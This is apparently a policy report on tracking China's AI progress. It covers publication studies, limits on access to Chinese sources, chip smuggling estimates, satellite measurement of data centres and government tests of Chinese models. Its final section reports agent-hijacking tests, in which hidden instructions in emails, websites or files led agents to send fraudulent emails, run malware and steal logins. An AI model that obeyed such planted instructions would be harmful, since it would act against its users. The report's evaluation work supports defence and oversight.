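Some of the clues look stronger in hindsight than they were. The School of Information Management had ranked first in 2015, so its second place in 2020 did not show a sudden rise, and the count covered AI papers of every kind. Both large grants were for brain imaging, which may or may not help build AI. The platform was a far better clue, and nobody had hidden it. Its name contained the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is on the project's own keyword list, so a working news alert would probably have caught it. Missing it is a reasonable argument for running such searches continuously.

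### What 850 papers showed

The 2023 study examined research on cognitive AI, which tries to reproduce abilities such as reasoning, memory and planning. CSET divided the field into a dozen topics and searched journal collections and the internet using Chinese and English terms for each. A paper received two points if a specialist approved it, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. About a third of the papers scored at least three points, and CSET used these to start new searches by author name. Later searches used funding codes, library classifications and lists of related papers. After several rounds of pruning, 850 papers remained, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

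The selected papers had more than 2,000 authors and covered all twelve topics. Of the 20 organisations the team had earlier picked out for their public statements about AGI, 17 had papers in the collection, averaging 25 each, compared with about four for Chinese institutions overall. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. The papers are good evidence that the scientists who talk about AGI also do research related to it. They are weaker evidence about China as a whole, because the team discarded thousands of papers on routine applications and chose the rest for their relevance to AGI. The team also made no comparable collection for the United States, where a similar search might have produced just as many papers.

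CSET also credited five Beijing institutions with 587 papers, or 70 per cent of the collection. That number is the sum of the five institutions' totals, so a paper with authors at both Peking University and BIGAI counts twice. Since the two work closely together, the real share is almost certainly lower, although Beijing would still lead.

### Back to Wuhan

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, studied the city again using a wider range of sources: local newspapers, government notices, institute websites, online maps and guides for grant applicants. In one development zone they found two institutes that state AGI as an aim. One works on a large model that handles text, images and sound. The other, set up by Peking University in 2022, is developing a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of software agents that would show officials the likely effects of their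 decisions. Its developers released version 1.0 in October 2024. Hannas and colleagues believe that Wuhan is the test bed for a new route to AGI, in which AI learns from contact with a real city, and that Beijing will extend the project to the whole country if it shows promise.

The institutes and their plans are well documented, but the larger conclusion depends heavily on promoters' claims. City newspapers and development zones have a strong incentive to describe local projects as historic. The computing centre's reported capacity, 400 petaflops in September 2024, is also less impressive than it sounds. At that rate, 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost six months without interruption. Wuhan has other centres, though, and the planned total for the city was much larger. Hannas and colleagues also cite a 2025 guide from China's main science-funding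 agency as confirmation that the state backs the simulator. In the passage they quote, the agency asks for realistic simulations based on physical principles but does not mention Wuhan or the simulator.

### What publication counts leave out

A paper count measures what researchers find interesting or what their funders will pay for. A paper about catastrophic forgetting adds one to the total whether it solves the problem or makes no progress. Citations and downloads help a little, but they measure the attention a paper receives, and they take time to build up.

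Companies are harder to track through their publications. None of the twelve most prolific institutions in the 2023 study is a company, although companies train most of the leading models. CSET warned that countries and laboratories do not usually share strategic research. American companies also withhold details. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. A company may also publish a technique long after first using it, or publish only the work that helps it recruit.

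A map of past publications cannot show where a new company will appear. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, was founded in 2023, after the period that the CSET study covered. CSET expected Beijing to remain the main centre of AGI development "or, at least, its most visible component". It said that a breakthrough could come from elsewhere, but anyone who used the study to decide where to look would have concentrated on the wrong city.

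The 2022 design also gave language models no special weight. Its keyword list includes "brain transplant" and "mind uploading" but not large language models. Hannas and colleagues knew about these models, since their seed list describes ones from Baidu and Alibaba, and the Baidu model had 260 billion parameters, but they were deliberately keeping several routes to general AI in view. ChatGPT appeared four months later. The 2023 study included generative models in one of its twelve topics but said they were not a specific focus.

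Better keywords can correct that omission quite easily. A broad list is also more likely than a narrower one to catch any early signs that a brain-inspired or embodied system is overtaking language models, since those signs might appear in journals that few people outside China read.

### Jobs, tenders, patents and company records

Because publications cover universities much better than companies, analysts need other public evidence. Job advertisements are among the most useful, since an employer has to tell applicants what the work is. In 2021 a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University advertised for people skilled in commonsense learning and visual causal reasoning, and Hannas and colleagues took this as a sign of where its research was going. Advertisements also help analysts estimate when work began. BIGAI was still recruiting staff in early 2021, which led Hannas and colleagues to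 think that work on the Wuhan platform had begun before BIGAI existed. But an employer may advertise a post and never fill it, or use fashionable words to attract better candidates.

A tender shows what a public body wants to buy, often with quantities and technical requirements. Tenders are good evidence of computing centres and police systems, but not of private laboratories, which can buy without announcing it. Patent applications name inventors and describe methods in detail, but patent offices usually publish them about 18 months after filing, a long delay in this field. Companies may also prefer to keep a training method secret rather than patent it.

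Company registers show a firm's owners and investors, which can link an unfamiliar start-up to a known scientist or a state fund. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose much more, including their accounts and major risks. Fundraising can lead a company to disclose similar detail, as it did at Z.ai.

Each of these traces is weak on its own, but they are more convincing together, especially if they come from people with different motives. A press release about a new laboratory is more credible if the laboratory is also hiring, has ordered equipment and has a building visible in satellite images.

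### Chinese sources are harder to reach

These methods work only if foreigners can read the sources. Hannas and colleagues relied heavily on China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database that holds over 90 per cent of the scholarly work published in China, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). In March 2023 China's internet regulator imposed new requirements on CNKI. From 1 April, foreign users lost full-text access to four kinds of material, including theses, conference proceedings and patents, according to the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023).

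The damage was smaller than many researchers feared. The main database of academic journals, which the watchboard relies on most, stayed open, according to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), a status list from CNKI's foreign distributor, was later updated to show that theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks had been restored by April 2024, but patents had not. CSET also lacked full-text theses for its 2023 study, but only because Georgetown's library did not subscribe to them. Based on the titles, CSET thought that a higher proportion of theses than of journal papers might be relevant.

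Access to commercial sources narrowed at about the same time. According to investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Chinese authorities restricted or cut off foreign access to databases of company registrations, patents and procurement documents. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) likened the restrictions to the United States closing JSTOR, Crunchbase and ZoomInfo, its best-known academic and business databases, to all outsiders at once. Some Chinese platforms now require a Chinese telephone number, which is linked to the owner's identity card.

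The problem is best measured for government websites, where analysts look for plans, subsidies and notices. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government sites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad. Only about 10 per cent of the sites were deliberately blocking foreign visitors, and most of the other failures came from slow or badly connected networks. The deliberate blocking was concentrated in certain provinces and cities, which suggests that it owes more to local officials responding to pressure from above than to a single national policy. Because the cause may differ between provinces, an analyst who cannot open a page may not know whether it is being withheld or the server is poor.

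Fear of foreign analysts is one reason public data is disappearing in China. Brussee cites a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets agency, which warned that harmless public information could become sensitive once somebody combined enough of it. In 2022 the State Council told officials to guard against this risk when they published government information. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, also names geopolitical tension as a main cause of the disappearing data, alongside more mundane ones.

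When analysts publish what they find, governments may remove the sources they used. After a United Nations report on Xinjiang quoted Chinese government websites in 2022, officials removed several of the pages and then put them back without the sensitive parts. A public watchboard would face the same risk each time it published a finding, so it needs to save copies of its sources and think carefully about which ones it names. CSET adds that secrecy also harms the country that imposes it, because rivals who cannot read its journals will send spies instead. The United States now also blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some government and military sites.

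### Has any government built one?

According to Hannas and colleagues, China has run a network for collecting foreign scientific information from public sources since 1958. They say it has a staff of about 100,000 and focuses mainly on the United States. They describe it as vastly larger and more effective than anything American, but they were also asking for money to build a competitor. In their account, the Chinese network is better at finding technology to copy than at giving early warning.

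In 2022, Hannas and colleagues knew of no comparable system in any liberal democracy, inside or outside the intelligence agencies. They proposed a modest team of eleven people, most of them linguists and analysts, who could cover Chinese AI and later expand to other subjects. They wrote that officials agreed in principle, but no agency was suited to take responsibility for it. Three years later, they still judged that the United States and its allies had no reliable way of tracking China's progress in AI.

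The US government has since given the subject more attention, but neither Trump's memorandum of June 2026 nor the House's intelligence bill is evidence of a working watchboard. An agency may have built one in secret, but then experts at universities and companies could not see it or correct its keyword list.

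## What do chips, power and data centres reveal?

Computing hardware is the easiest part of a foreign AGI programme to measure. A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that hold them can use as much electricity as a small city and have to get rid of the heat. Only a few companies design such chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. An outsider can therefore count the chips as manufacturers sell and ship them, or look for the buildings. Both methods show how much computing somebody could do, but give much less evidence of what they are doing.

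Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes open data on AI hardware. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The unit measures rated speed rather than work done in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so one H100-equivalent of Huawei chips probably does less work than a real H100.

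### Counting chips

Epoch AI estimates sales of American chips from the revenue that Nvidia and other sellers report, then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. The results slightly overstate how many chips are in use at a given time, because weeks or months can pass between a chip's delivery and its first use.

Huawei publishes nothing comparable, so estimates of its output depend on its essential supplies. The scarcest is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of it in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of computing power this year at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, gives a figure of less than 1 per cent, but he counts only Huawei's newest chips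 and compares them with the output of all its American competitors.

Customs records show where chips go. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. Differences between two countries' records of the same trade can also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it is not proof. Shipping goods through a third port can produce the same gap, because importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries often record where they were sent next.

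### How many chips has China smuggled?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of the amount, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

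Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

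The estimate of how many chips have been smuggled depends most on the share that has gone undetected. If the authorities and the press have found 80 per cent of the smuggled chips, the 300,000 known chips imply a total of 375,000, but if they have found 10 per cent, the total is 3 million. Epoch AI's central assumption is that they have found 25 per cent. It based this partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

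Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million of it reached China, and Epoch AI infers from other passages in the indictment that they believe at least half of the chips did. In the other case, according to press reports, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

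Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent of each other. CNAS (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The newsletter ChinaTalk built its later estimate on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took parts of its grey-market model from CNAS, so an error by CNAS could appear in all three. Procurement records are firmer evidence but cover very few chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

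### The American and Chinese stocks

Epoch AI says that the 300,000 chips in known smuggling allegations equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings the total to 1.9 million, and uncertainty about smuggling alone gives a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million. The *AI Chip Owners* database leaves out smuggled chips, so it may miss a third of China's computing power.

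The world total was about 20 million. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of it, or roughly 14 million. That is about seven times the Chinese total. Both stocks are now larger, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

### Rented computing

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. ByteDance and Alibaba train language models on advanced American chips in third countries, according to Bresnick. If a Chinese developer rents an American company's data centre in Malaysia, the chips there count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Analysts of Chinese AGI programmes need to count chips by user.

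The hardest estimate to make is how much US compute China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. This is a ceiling for all customers together, and the Chinese share is unknown. If it were 5 per cent, China would be renting 450,000 H100-equivalents, which would add nearly a quarter to its own stock.

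Cloud companies know who pays them, although a customer may be acting for somebody else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme, like those banks use, to learn how China uses American computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia wants Congress to explicitly authorise such rules in law.

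### Finding and measuring a site

Epoch AI's satellite work shows how much an outsider can learn about a building without entering it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- rows of cooling units with large fans, on the roof or beside the building
- a line of backup generators, usually diesel
- an electrical substation nearby, which in China often has a building over it.

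Free, low-resolution satellite images show when workers clear the land for a data centre and put on its roofs. Analysts then buy sharper images, in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, and count the cooling fans. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so analysts can estimate the data centre's power from its cooling capacity, and its number of chips from its power.

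At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the building implied. The method failed at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where analysts mistook the equipment for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, and the model does not yet work for them.

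Epoch AI reports that its cooling model's estimates have been between 77 and 118 per cent of other available figures. But it had adjusted the model using those same figures, so this is an easy test. Overall, it estimates that its power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began in October 2023. Analysts judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because blurred colours on its cooling fans indicated that they were turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building but none above the second, which still had a crane over it. Two months later the second building had turning fans and parked cars. By August the site had an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of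 the computing power at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world.

The chip count at Horinger is less certain than the power figure. Analysts inferred which Huawei chips were inside and assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. Thermal images could help show which buildings are busy. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone images, but a foreign government could not easily fly a drone over Inner Mongolia without permission, and thermal images from satellites are much less detailed.

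### Permits and grid connections

In the United States, paperwork supplies much of the missing information. Backup generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs a permit that lists their number and power. Grid operators announce large new customers, and applications for tax relief may name the owner. Epoch AI had six sources for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which put each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on an estimate of 147 MW.

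Permits describe plans that may change. Backup power is also a less reliable guide than it used to be, because the largest AI sites increasingly install too little to run at full load.

Few countries publish as much as the United States, so Beijing can measure American data centres more easily than Washington can measure Chinese ones. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned sites because they had too little information. Epoch AI's database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent, and most of its sites are American. Adding up the known sites in each country would therefore exaggerate the American lead.

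### From a building to a training run

Suppose satellite images and a permit suggest a site draws 140 MW. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and a whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The site could therefore run 100,000 H100s. If the power estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.4, the number of chips could be anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000.

Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and the share of the rated speed that goes into training is called utilisation. With 40 per cent utilisation and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is

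100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the site's power at 140 MW. For the other chip types, it uses the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger today and projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. It also assumes a site draws 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, the typical ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*.

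| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 per cent utilisation | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 50 per cent utilisation | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 60-day run | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 180-day run | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Google's projected chips at Omaha | 8.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit arithmetic on H100s | 6.9 × 10²⁶ |

Chip type affects the total more than utilisation or the length of the run does. The total is 8 × 10²⁵ under the three lowest assumptions and 1.9 × 10²⁷ under the three highest. An analyst who knew the site's power exactly could therefore still be uncertain by a factor of 24, even before accounting for 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier developers now use.

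Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a useful comparison because Meta published unusually full figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion text fragments. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total that Meta reported. Meta also said that training took 30.84 million H100-hours, which implies about 35 per cent utilisation. The assumption of 40 per cent is therefore reasonable, and the hypothetical site could train a model with nine times as much compute as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

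Horinger could do almost as much. Under the same assumptions and with 16-bit arithmetic, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would supply 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if Huawei's chips performed as rated and were all used to train one model. A site far smaller than Colossus 2 can therefore still be large enough for a serious training run.

### What the hardware cannot show

Turning fans and a full car park are signs that a data centre is working, but they don't show whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of small experiments. The user may also be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user, although Google owns the chips and the site is in a country with good public records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing between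 research, training and serving customers, but satellite images cannot show that division.

A training run may also be spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better methods of distributed training to let many data centres work as one. An analyst who measured each site separately might then conclude that none was large enough for the run. They therefore think governments should put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret buildings. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other checks. Both reports are about states that are trying to hide something. Most of the companies that Epoch AI watches are not, so the chance of finding a deliberately hidden site has to be considered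 separately.

Hardware also doesn't show how good the algorithms are. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months.

Falling compute needs quickly undermine any fixed compute threshold. Biden's revoked reporting rule, for instance, applied to training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If compute needs halve every eight months, a developer can match the performance of a 10²⁶ run two years later with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, one eighth as many. At the fast end of the range, it needs only 3.6 × 10²⁴, and at the slow end 3 × 10²⁵. A regulator would have to lower the threshold and watch many more sites, or miss a growing number of capable models.

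The eight-month figure is an average and may not apply to every developer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If so, small developers gained much less than large ones. Both studies also cover only the years up to 2023, before companies began to spend heavily on training models to reason.

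### Checking where a chip is

A location check would let a manufacturer or government follow a chip after its sale. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow its location to a region. A delay can make the chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

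*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of this technique on H100s. The check needs no site visit, which is attractive for the Commerce Department's export-control office because it has very few staff for the job. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would at least know where to start. But a location check does not reveal who is using the chip or what for, so it would not solve the problem of rented computing.

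The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. It was still not law in early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* lists related proposals, including one to let Congress block individual chip exports and one to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Singapore.

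In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the requirements were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

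Nvidia also objects that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that supports the bill, replies that the bill does not require any mechanism that could impair a chip, such as a kill switch. This answers the fear of remote shutdown better than the fear of spying, since a chip that reports its location to an American company gives away information by design.

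China's government has made the same complaint. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. China later restricted imports of the H20, but it had other reasons too, including its wish to build up Huawei.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that certain cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, a very small share of the millions in use. The requirement does not help track chips that smugglers have already moved, and it cannot apply to Huawei's chips. If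 tracking pushes Chinese developers towards domestic chips, American analysts will have to rely more on satellite images and estimates of Huawei's output.

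## What can be learned by testing a foreign model?

Testing a finished model shows what a laboratory achieved, while chip counts and satellite images show only what it might have trained. In most tests by the American and British governments, leading Chinese models have performed about as well as American models from four to eight months earlier. Test scores are much less informative about how a laboratory got its results.

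### Obtaining the model

An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own computers. A closed model's weights stay private, so the evaluator has to pay for access and send questions over the internet to a copy the developer controls.

CAISI downloads Chinese models where it can. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff copied the weights of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to cloud servers. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and, to check that they had set the model up correctly, repeated two public tests for which the company had reported scores. Because CAISI ran its own copy, Z.ai could not see the questions, swap the model halfway through or withdraw it. However, CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which may behave differently, for instance if the company adds filters.

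American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so CAISI accesses them through cloud services. For its latest capability tests, it used versions with the developers' filters switched off, because refusals would have counted as failures. A foreign government is unlikely to be given such versions. If Beijing or Delhi bought ordinary access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, refusals could make the model look worse at hacking than it is.

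### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be exam questions or agent tasks, in which the model can run commands, look at the results and try again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gave every model the same agent software and budgets. It used nine benchmarks in five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and committed to them in advance so that it could not pick the ones that suited its conclusions.

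To combine the results, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with a single level of ability and each task as a question with a single level of difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI then plots the scores against release dates and works out how much earlier American models reached the same level. The method is simple and predicts results well, but it gives each model only one score, even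 if the model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking.

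That November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model so far, but CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi did no better than V3.1 on one set of hacking tasks, scoring 40 per cent, but beat it on another by 50.5 per cent to 36.7. It also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how capable V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was. By DeepSeek's figures, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming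 language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* followed in July 2026. A month earlier, CNAS had complained that AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model. The study found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI had tested internally in 2025. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

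The range of four to seven months does not quite fit the institute's own results. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on that test.

| Model and test | Nearest American match | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek's chosen tests | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
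| V4 Pro, CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| V4 Pro, UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| V4 Pro, UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

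Broader estimates also differ. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Using the same index, it later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The two estimates cover different groups, because some leading open models of that period were American and some Chinese models were closed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

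A lag in months is also of little use for predicting the future. GLM-5.2 caught up with a February model in June, but in April GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured. The institute warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. When American models improve quickly, a constant lag in months also means a growing gap in ability.

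The most recent joint test shows how much two models released close together can differ in ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. But K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

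### Are Chinese models cheaper?

In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. But by 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

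UK AISI found a far larger difference in cost. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI had compared V4 Pro with the most competitive American model of similar ability, a small one, while UK AISI used Opus 4.5, the leading model that V4 Pro had matched at hacking. A business choosing a model would find CAISI's comparison more useful. Neither comparison shows what a Chinese programme costs to run, because both use advertised prices and a company can sell below cost.

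### How easily can an attacker misuse or mislead them?

The best-known security finding concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details.

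The comparison used R1-0528, which CAISI described as the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested. But a ratio does not show how often the attacks worked, since success rates of 1 and 12 per cent give the same ratio as 5 and 60 per cent. The finding also covers only one company's models in 2025, and CAISI's later results for another company's model, GLM-5.2, were quite different. None of 31 published hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 in the final test. When software searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open models but not for as long as the closed American ones.

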